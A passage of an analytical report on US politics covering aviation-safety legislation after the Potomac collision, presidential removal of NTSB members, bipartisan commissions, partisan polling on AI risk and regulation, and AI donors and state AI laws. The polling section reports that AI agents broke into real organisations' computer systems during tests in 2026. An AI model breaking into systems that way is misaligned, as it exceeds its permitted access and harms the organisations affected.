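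The leaders of the House Transportation Committee, again one from each party, preferred their own broader bill that tried to address all 50 recommendations. The NTSB backed it in March after revisions, but most of the victims' families wanted tougher requirements, according to PBS. The House passed it, and negotiations between the chambers lasted from the spring until the end of the year. Negotiators agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft in November and those for military aircraft a few weeks later, according to Newsday's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

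Leaders of four committees announced the final agreement on December 7, 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, gives 2031 as the deadline for installing ADS-B In. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine military flights, training flights and flights carrying most officials will have to broadcast their position, and auditors will check how often agencies use the remaining exemption. The committees expected to attach the agreement to a year-end spending package, so 22 months after the collision it was close to becoming law but had not passed.

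The delay had little to do with party. Each bill had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and the disputes were between the two chambers and between safety advocates and the military. Trump's claim about hiring did not become a Republican position on the bills, probably because a member could believe it and still want pilots to see nearby aircraft. The NTSB's findings gave both committees the same list of problems to work from. But aviation safety was a bipartisan subject long before the crash, so the board was not the only reason the parties cooperated.

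### Presidential power to remove members

While the NTSB was investigating the collision, its independence came into question. By law, the president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On May 5, 2025, a White House official dismissed Vice Chair Alvin Brown, a Democrat, by email without giving a reason. Brown sued a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

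In March 2026, less than six weeks after the vote on the collision, Trump fired Todd Inman, a Republican member who had been the board's public face at the crash site. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the firing "a political hit job" (Funk 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, took Brown's seat that month, leaving two members from each party and one vacancy. Aviation experts considered the two removals an unusual degree of interference, according to FLYING's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House*.

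The administration argued that the legal protection for members was unconstitutional. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies without cause. The ruling made an exception for the Federal Reserve (Viviani, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

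Lower courts soon applied the ruling to safety agencies. In September an appeals court upheld the firing of three Democrats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). On October 31 a federal judge dismissed Brown's suit, holding that the president must be free to remove NTSB members because they exercise executive power. The judge also rejected Brown's claim of racial discrimination and dismissed a second case, *Brown v. Deleeuw*, which challenged the right of Brown's replacement to hold the seat.

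Supporters of this power argue that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president controls who runs it. That argument is strongest for agencies that write rules or punish companies. It is weaker for a board whose main task is to find out what happened, because the president also runs the FAA and the Army, both of which the board had to criticize in this case.

The statute still limits the NTSB to three members from one party, but it does not require a president to appoint anyone from the other party. Three members are enough to conduct business, so a president could now remove every member from the other party, leave two seats empty and run the board with three members of the same party.

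That has not happened. The board contradicted Trump's account of the collision nearly nine months after Brown's removal, and Jennifer Homendy, the Democrat who chairs it, was still in office in December 2026. Since Trump fired one member from each party, the risk that members of both parties will hesitate to displease him may be more immediate than the risk that Republicans will dominate the board.

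### Four commissions

The NTSB already exists when an accident happens, so nobody has to vote for an investigation. A commission is harder to start because politicians have to set it up after the event, when they can already guess whom it might embarrass.

| Commission | Membership | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | Five from each party | Unanimous report, July 2004 |
| Financial crisis | Six chosen by Democrats, four by Republicans | Majority report and two dissents, January 2011 |
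| January 6 attack on the Capitol | Five chosen by each party (proposed) | Blocked in the Senate, May 2021 |
| COVID-19 | Twelve in the main Senate proposal | Never created |

President George W. Bush at first opposed the 9/11 Commission but gave way in late 2002 under pressure from victims' families. Its chair was Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, and its vice chair was Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman. The commission could issue a subpoena only if both men agreed or six of the ten members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone.

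Kean and Hamilton wanted a unanimous report and focused on recounting the attacks rather than judging individuals. The historian Ernest May, who helped write the report, later said that as a result the drafters balanced criticism of each administration with praise and were too gentle with Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush.

The commission published its report in July 2004, during a presidential campaign, and both candidates endorsed most of its advice. The report's main proposal was a single director to oversee all the intelligence agencies. House Republicans held up the bill in November, mainly because they feared that the Pentagon would lose control of intelligence that soldiers needed. After the families and the White House pressed for a vote, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December, by 336–75 in the House and 89–2 in the Senate.

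Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, with six Democratic appointees and four Republican ones. The Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed weak regulation and reckless banks. Three of the Republicans put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies that encouraged risky home loans. All three explanations suited positions on regulation that the commissioners' parties already held. The dissenters gave up little by refusing to sign, because Congress had passed its main response, the Dodd–Frank Act, six months before the report appeared.

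The proposed January 6 commission closely followed the 9/11 model. Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, and John Katko, a Republican, negotiated the bill, and the House passed it 252–175 in May 2021 with 35 Republican votes. The Senate vote was 54–35 in favor, with six Republicans in support, but the bill needed 60 votes. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, argued that the commission would duplicate existing investigations. Some Republicans also worried that it would keep attention on Trump before the 2022 elections, although the bill required the commission to finish by the end of 2021. House Democrats then created a select committee. Speaker Nancy Pelosi rejected two of the Republicans' choices, their leader withdrew the others, and the only two Republicans who served were critics of Trump.

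A COVID-19 commission had wider support at first. In March 2022 a Senate committee voted 20–2 for a pandemic bill that would have created one. Congress passed many of the bill's other provisions that December but dropped the commission. A group of experts led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, published its own account in 2023. Republicans on a House subcommittee concluded in 2024 that the virus probably came from a laboratory, and Democrats issued a separate report.

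### What makes agreement more likely

Equal membership seems to help, since a majority that can publish a report without the minority's support has less reason to compromise. But the proposal for a January 6 commission failed even though it also had equal membership. Parties may also choose equal membership because they already expect to agree, in which case it is partly a result of cooperation.

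The subject of the inquiry probably matters more. Clinton and Bush had both failed to stop al-Qaeda, so each party could expect some criticism and had a reason to keep it mild. An inquiry into January 6 would have centered on one party's leader, who might run again. But shared responsibility is not enough to produce an inquiry. Trump and Biden had both managed the pandemic, and neither party's leaders seemed eager to have their decisions examined.

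Organized families have also made a difference. Relatives of 9/11 victims pressed Bush to accept the 9/11 Commission, then pressed Congress to act on its report. Relatives of the Potomac victims repeatedly went to the Capitol, where they set out 67 empty chairs in November 2026. COVID-19 killed far more people, but victims' families did not form a comparably influential lobby. All of this evidence comes from four commissions that differed in many ways at once, so it can suggest what helps but not how much each feature matters.

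### Whether agreed facts lead to law

The 9/11 Commission is the best case for the claim that agreement on facts produces legislation, but Congress was selective about which of its recommendations to follow. In December 2005 the former commissioners graded the government's progress on their 41 recommendations and gave 17 of them a D or an F. Congress has also largely ignored their advice to reduce the number of committees that oversee homeland security, which would take some power away from many members.

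Agreement on the facts does not always lead to legislation. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the state's two senators, Republican JD Vance and Democrat Sherrod Brown, introduced a rail safety bill. A committee approved it 16–11, with most Republicans opposed to the new requirements. The NTSB published its findings in June 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

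Congress can also pass laws without agreeing on the facts. It passed the Dodd–Frank Act while Republicans and Democrats still disagreed about what had caused the financial crisis, because Democrats and a few Republicans had 60 votes in the Senate. It reformed the count of electoral votes in 2022 without a January 6 commission. Evidence that the current law has failed can win over Krehbiel's pivotal senator, but it doesn't remove other objections, such as cost.

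An investigation can stay nonpartisan without getting its advice adopted. The NTSB has long reported that about 80 percent of its recommendations lead to action it considers acceptable. Most need no vote in Congress, because the board sends them to agencies, companies and state governments. In March 2025, for example, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route near Reagan National whenever planes were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed almost immediately.

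An 80 percent rate can hide the most important failures, because a checklist change counts as much as a new system for every aircraft. At that rate, recipients would eventually carry out 40 of the 50 recommendations on the Potomac collision, but without Congress, ADS-B In could have been among the other ten. The rate also doesn't measure delay. The NTSB began recommending automatic braking systems for trains after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them in October 2008, about a month after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

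The FAA's refusal to adopt an NTSB recommendation can be justified, since the FAA has to weigh costs and side effects that the NTSB can leave aside. The board has long wanted children under two to have their own seats on planes instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA declined to require this because the price of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous.

Congress can also act quickly on measures that investigators did not recommend. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the NTSB found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. In 2010, Congress easily passed a law that, among other changes, generally required airline copilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, although both Colgan pilots had more than that.

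## What American voters of each party think about AI risk

Most Democrats and most Republicans want stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and most in both parties think it is developing too fast. But between 2024 and 2026 they came to disagree more about how serious the risks are and whether companies can manage them, and they switched positions on whether to trust the government.

A voter can fear AI and still doubt that the government can regulate it, or want new rules and trust neither party to write them. The gap between the parties is different for each of these opinions, and some gaps have grown while others have shrunk or reversed.

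### Concern about AI

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were mainly concerned.

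McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of all adults who were mainly concerned fell only from 52 to 50 percent over the same two years. The gap could therefore close only if Republicans became less worried and Democrats more so. If the parties were of equal size, about 60 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats would have been mainly concerned in 2023, and concern would then have fallen by roughly 10 points among Republicans and risen by about 6 among Democrats.

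Age may account for a little of this. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 42 to 47 percent among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell from 61 to 56 percent among those 65 and over. These 5-point shifts are too small to close a 15-point gap between parties. In June 2026, 52 percent of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed were mainly concerned, the same share as in 2023.

The gap between the parties in 2026 was wider when polls asked about stronger views of AI risk. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and found that 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact. In a September poll for The Economist, 53 percent of Democrats but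 only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). That poll covered 1,401 registered voters rather than all adults (Economist/YouGov, 2026), which may have affected the gap slightly. Republicans seem to share the worry but feel it less strongly.

Differences in people's own experience of AI do not explain the gap between the parties. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of 17,369 workers who reported how often they used AI in their role in up to four surveys in 2024 and 2025. The share who used it at least a few times a week rose from 13.2 to 27.8 percent among Democrats and from 9.6 to 22.5 percent among Republicans. But 57 percent of the Democrats' responses came from college graduates, compared with 30 percent of the Republicans', and graduates use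 AI much more at work. Among workers with similar education, industries and occupations, the difference in use disappeared. About 14 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years.

In an October 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So were 26 percent of frequent AI users, compared with 58 percent of people who rarely or never used it. Democrats' greater use of AI should, if anything, make them less anxious than Republicans, so something other than familiarity with the technology must explain the gap between the parties.

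### Support for rules

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In the same poll, 62 percent of voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. In Navigator's poll that month, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation rather than less.

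Pollsters' own politics could produce such results. Navigator advises progressives on how to present their policies, and a finding that the public wants more regulation suits them. Rasmussen Reports, whose polls tend to be more favorable to Republicans, is a useful check. In September it asked 1,074 likely voters whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Sixty-four percent chose regulation and 26 percent chose the free market, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Navigator's figure for all adults was 66 percent. The questions differ, but the two pollsters' results are only two points apart despite their opposite leanings.

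Agreement was broader still when the question did not mention government. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. It names no sponsor, so readers cannot judge what the pollsters hoped to find. The poll began the day after President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", though many respondents had probably not yet heard the remark.

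Respondents to a question like that don't have to weigh safety against anything else. When a Politico poll the same month asked whether to slow down AI if that meant falling behind other countries, respondents were split, though some 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters gave particular weight to staying ahead.

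A poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC on September 24–28 found a similar pattern. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The parties hardly differed on either (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). They did differ on two older issues, with Democrats giving more weight to limiting environmental harm and Republicans giving more to competing with countries such as China.

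Data centers bring the partisan dispute over the environment into AI policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported limits on building them, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 points on regulation in general. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that a 2025 University of Chicago poll found a gap of only 13 points in concern about AI's environmental impact, smaller than for any other industry in the poll. The 13-point and 26-point gaps do not show a trend, because concern about an impact is different from support for a construction limit. But they suggest that AI policy is most likely to divide voters when it involves a subject the parties already disagree on, as airport security did in 2001 when it became a question of federal jobs.

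### Trust in regulators and companies

Voters' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI followed the change of president. In 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In the formula for polarization, the change is

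(74 − 61) − (54 − 70) = 29 points.

The two parties had swapped sides by 2026, but they were slightly closer together than before, 13 points apart instead of 16. People were probably judging the administration more than anything about AI, since Democrats' distrust did not extend to regulators elsewhere. In Pew's 2025 survey, 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. A CBS News poll found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were split.

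Many Democrats want strict rules but do not trust the officials who would enforce them, and many Republicans who trust those officials may see less need for a law, which makes drafting one difficult. Outside experts may offer a way around this. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. In the seven-country pandemic experiment by Flores and colleagues, experts also won support from both sides.

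Views of AI companies have followed a different course, because in 2024 there was almost no partisan gap to reverse. That year 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 percent. The same divide appears in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of prominent companies' reputations. Axios reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher on the poll's reputation scale among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

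Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans. The scores for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, are consistent with that. Anthropic angered the administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans were following Trump's lead, they should have given less of a boost to a company in open conflict with him, and Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point. But Anthropic also ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th, so it may have had qualities that people in both parties liked.

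Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, but Republicans were still the most trusting. Gallup asked about businesses in general, many of which use AI without developing it, whereas Pew also asked about AI development.

### Which party voters prefer on AI

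Polls in the fall of 2026 gave different impressions of how large an advantage Democrats had on AI. Rasmussen described their lead in September as "significant". In the AP-NORC poll a week later, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither. In an Ipsos (2026) poll of about 1,270 adults, conducted October 9–13 for ABC News and The Washington Post, 26 percent trusted Democrats more and 19 percent trusted Republicans more, while 6 percent trusted both equally and 49 percent trusted neither.

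Much of the difference between the last two polls could be due to chance. The margin of error on a lead of this kind is about 4 points in each poll, so the true lead could have been the same in both.

The answer choices may also affect the size of the lead. Among people in the Ipsos poll who chose one party over the other, Democrats led by 58 percent to 42. A question that offered only the two parties could therefore turn a 7-point lead into a 16-point one without anyone changing their mind. It may also matter that Rasmussen polled likely voters, who probably have firmer party preferences than other adults. Rasmussen's own leaning probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would favor Republicans.

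Ipsos found Democrats 8 points ahead among registered voters in the race for the House, so even their clearer lead on AI, 7 points, is about what a generally more popular party would have. On healthcare, an issue on which voters have long trusted Democrats more, they led by 23 points. The share of people who trusted neither party was larger for AI than for any of the other 12 issues in the poll. In an AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters said their own side was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

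Neither party yet owned AI as an issue, so neither could count on gaining votes merely by getting people to think about it. This gives politicians in both parties some reason to compete for the same cautious voters.

### Whether the AI break-ins widened the gap

In July 2026 AI agents broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests, and more such cases came to light over the summer. If voters reacted to these events along party lines, the gaps between Democrats and Republicans should have widened afterwards. The table below shows each gap as the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive number means more Democrats than Republicans held the view.

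| Question | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | −15 (2023) | +1 (June 2025) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | −16 (2024) | +13 (February 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | −1 (2024) | +12 (February 2026) |
| OpenAI's reputation (score) | −1 (2024) | −12 (2026) |
| AI is developing too fast | +9 (May 2026) | +12 (July 2026) |
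| AI's risks are "very serious" | — | +24 (September 2026) |
| Safety before innovation | — | +7 (September 2026) |
| Stricter or more regulation | — | +13 and +19 (October 2026) |
| Limits on data centers | — | +26 (October 2026) |

The break-ins cannot have caused the first three changes, which happened before them. The best available comparison is the question about speed, which YouGov asked for The Economist in both May and July. In May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). On July 25–27, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought so (YouGov, 2026).

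The polls do not show that people became less worried. All 1,549 respondents in the May Economist/YouGov (2026) poll chose one of three answers about AI's speed, whereas 11 percent of the 1,559 in July gave no view. Among those who gave a view, 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast in both months. The gap between the parties grew by 3 points, but chance alone could move it by about 10 in samples of this size. News of the break-ins may also not have reached most people by late July.

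AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point partisan gap on speed, up from 9 points in YouGov's May poll, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answering "too quickly". Democrats' views seem to have held steady while Republicans became less worried. We would expect this if Republicans had heard their president play down the danger, and the change in the gap is a little more than chance would usually produce.

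But YouGov draws its samples from volunteers, while AP-NORC recruits its panel through random selection. In May, YouGov found people over 65 the most likely to think AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC found more concern among adults under 30 than among those over 60. When two polls differ that much on age, a difference in their partisan gaps is weak evidence that the partisan gap really changed.

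Answers to other repeated questions suggest a modest shift across the whole electorate. Support for regulation rose from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in September in Rasmussen's polls, and from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026 in Navigator's. The share of voters who opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets rose from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in October 2026, according to 商傳媒's account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the war with Iran began between those dates.

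This evidence doesn't rule out a moderate partisan reaction. A survey that questioned the same people in June and September, like the one Rogowski and Tucker used for the Sandy Hook shooting, would give a far better answer. On present evidence, the parties had already diverged on trust before the break-ins, which did not close the gap.

### How firmly voters hold these views

AI became more prominent during 2026 but remained a secondary issue. Navigator asks people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested that year. In October, 61 percent chose inflation, 44 percent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 percent chose healthcare. A senator who ignores the majority that supports AI rules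 therefore runs a limited risk, as does one who ignores the majority that supports background checks for gun buyers.

People who rarely think about a subject also tend to give answers that depend on how the question is worded. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the "future development" of AI. Optimists narrowly outnumbered pessimists, by 44 percent to 41. Two months later, YouGov asked about AI's long-term effects on society, and pessimists outnumbered optimists by 51 percent to 25. Opinion may have soured a little between the polls, but a swing that large is probably due more to the wording, since someone can expect AI to keep improving and still dread what it will do.

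Republicans seem especially unsure about Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president and almost none were unsure. On AI policy, 40 percent approved, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 4 percent approved of his handling of AI policy and 86 percent disapproved. The 36-point gap in approval therefore reflects Republican indecision as well as firm Democratic opposition.

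The same poll asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42 percent answered innovation, 28 percent answered safety and 30 percent were not sure, although 73 percent put safety first themselves. Many Republicans who prioritized safety therefore either thought Trump disagreed with them or were unsure of his position. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Most voters thought this of both the administration and Congress and wanted new regulations, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) also notes.

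Voters in this position might follow a clear party cue. An experiment could measure the effect by showing everyone the same AI rule, such as mandatory safety tests, and changing only the politician who proposes it. Endorsements from well-known politicians had a large effect in the pandemic experiments by Flores and colleagues, and AI, like the pandemic in 2020, is a newer issue in party politics than guns. If the comparison holds, a political leader's campaign for or against a particular AI bill could shift opinion substantially.

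Cues would reach voters who already have beliefs about AI, though. Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what they thought AI does to workers and consumers, then grouped them by their beliefs about who wins and who loses. A significant share saw AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers' skills. Those beliefs already followed party lines, and they predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Borwein et al. conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

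That conclusion is plausible for jobs, where the parties have long offered different remedies. It is less certain for the risk that AI escapes human control, because Democrats and Republicans want nearly the same thing and have no long-standing dispute about it. The Republicans who told pollsters they were unsure about Trump's AI policy could come to support or oppose it, and much depends on whether the leaders they trust present AI safety as limiting powerful technology companies or as helping China.

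## How American politicians and donors have lined up on AI

By late 2026, neither party's leaders had given their supporters one clear message on AI. Democratic and Republican legislators had passed some of the first state AI laws together, Republicans had fought one another over whether states should make such laws, and rival groups of AI donors had funded campaigns in both parties.

### How state legislators began to divide

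In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, when few legislators had a party position on AI to follow. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the debates over laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

The survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could produce a gap of up to 18 points between the two parties' answers.

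Legislators in both parties worried about AI but disagreed about the government's role. Given two statements to choose from, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The gap between the parties varied by use. About half of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed its benefits, but the parties were only 3 points apart on self-driving cars.

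The debates suggested four triggers of party division.

| Trigger | Example with little division | Example with more division |
|---|---|---|
| How legislators define the problem | Secret algorithms (Idaho, 2019) | Racial bias in insurance prices (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which policy tool they choose | Telling job applicants that AI will review their interviews (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
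| Who takes part | Academics (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which existing policy area the issue joins | Government use of technology (Idaho, 2019) | Regulation of private insurers (Colorado, 2021) |

A new issue like AI could belong to several policy areas, each with its own interest groups and patterns of party conflict. Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" to mean trying to place a bill in whichever area gives it the best chance.

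Idaho passed a law on pretrial risk assessment algorithms, which help courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped that requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the algorithms worked. A civil liberties advocate won over some of the bill's opponents by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid. They could now treat the bill as one about government technology rather than crime, and it passed unanimously.

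Lobbying may have mattered as much as the argument. A trade association for the bail industry helped draft the bill, because algorithms that free more defendants without bail threaten its members' business. Republicans could therefore support both regulation and an established industry.

The two Colorado laws are harder to interpret. Republicans opposed the 2021 insurance law as a bloc, but a year later some voted to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and schools. The second bill concerned public agencies instead of private companies, six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Each of these differences could have helped it win Republican votes, so the comparison cannot show which trigger matters most. The study also left out bills that failed, where the triggers may have been strongest.

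Jacobson and colleagues warn that some early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a duty to notify people to avoid stricter rules, while Democrats could accept it as a first step toward them. If so, agreement should have weakened once legislators proposed real obligations for AI companies.

### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, the main dispute over AI in Congress became preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May the House voted 215–214 to pass President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules and that delay would help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones.

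The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, but several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

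The 99–1 vote overstates how far senators agreed. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Many senators objected to this particular ban but not to every national standard. The vote does show that the moratorium's supporters could not find 50 votes in a Republican Senate.

Republican leaders tried again that fall but could not get preemption into the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself override a state law, so Trump also directed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, continued to defend the states' right to regulate AI.

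Frances Lee found that presidents usually push the parties apart when they take a position, but Trump's position on preempting state AI laws divided Republicans instead. In February 2026, the White House opposed a Utah Republican's bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans, and the bill died.

The first states to pass laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, all had Democratic governors and legislatures. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state senate approved the final version 29–8. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the count was close to a party-line vote.

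New York's RAISE Act had much broader support. It passed the state senate 58–1 and the assembly 119–22 in June 2025. Given the number of Democrats in each chamber, at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican assembly members must have voted for it. The vote is evidence that Republicans won't always reject obligations for AI companies, although minority legislators risk little by supporting a popular bill that would pass anyway.

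Democrats also disagreed among themselves about how strict state AI laws should be. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, which former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had also opposed. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025. Up to mid-2026, though, Democrats mostly defended state laws, and the sharpest conflict over who should regulate AI was among Republicans.

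### Super PACs on both sides

Campaign donors also crossed party lines. Two rival networks of super PACs each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

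Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in this network, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PACs.

Gage estimates that AI super PACs spent $72.3 million in total, with $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger safeguards and $27.9 million from groups that oppose regulation. Another tracker, which Stan cites, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

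The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, and 42 percent of that went to the Democratic primary for one House seat in New York City. Leading the Future, the industry's network, paid for attacks on Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. The results of these races are therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of either network's policies. The $50 million of campaigning also did little to teach partisans which position on AI was their party's.

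Smaller groups did make AI an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which draws money from tech workers and teachers' unions, ran advertisements against candidates in both parties over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI.

### The November 2026 elections

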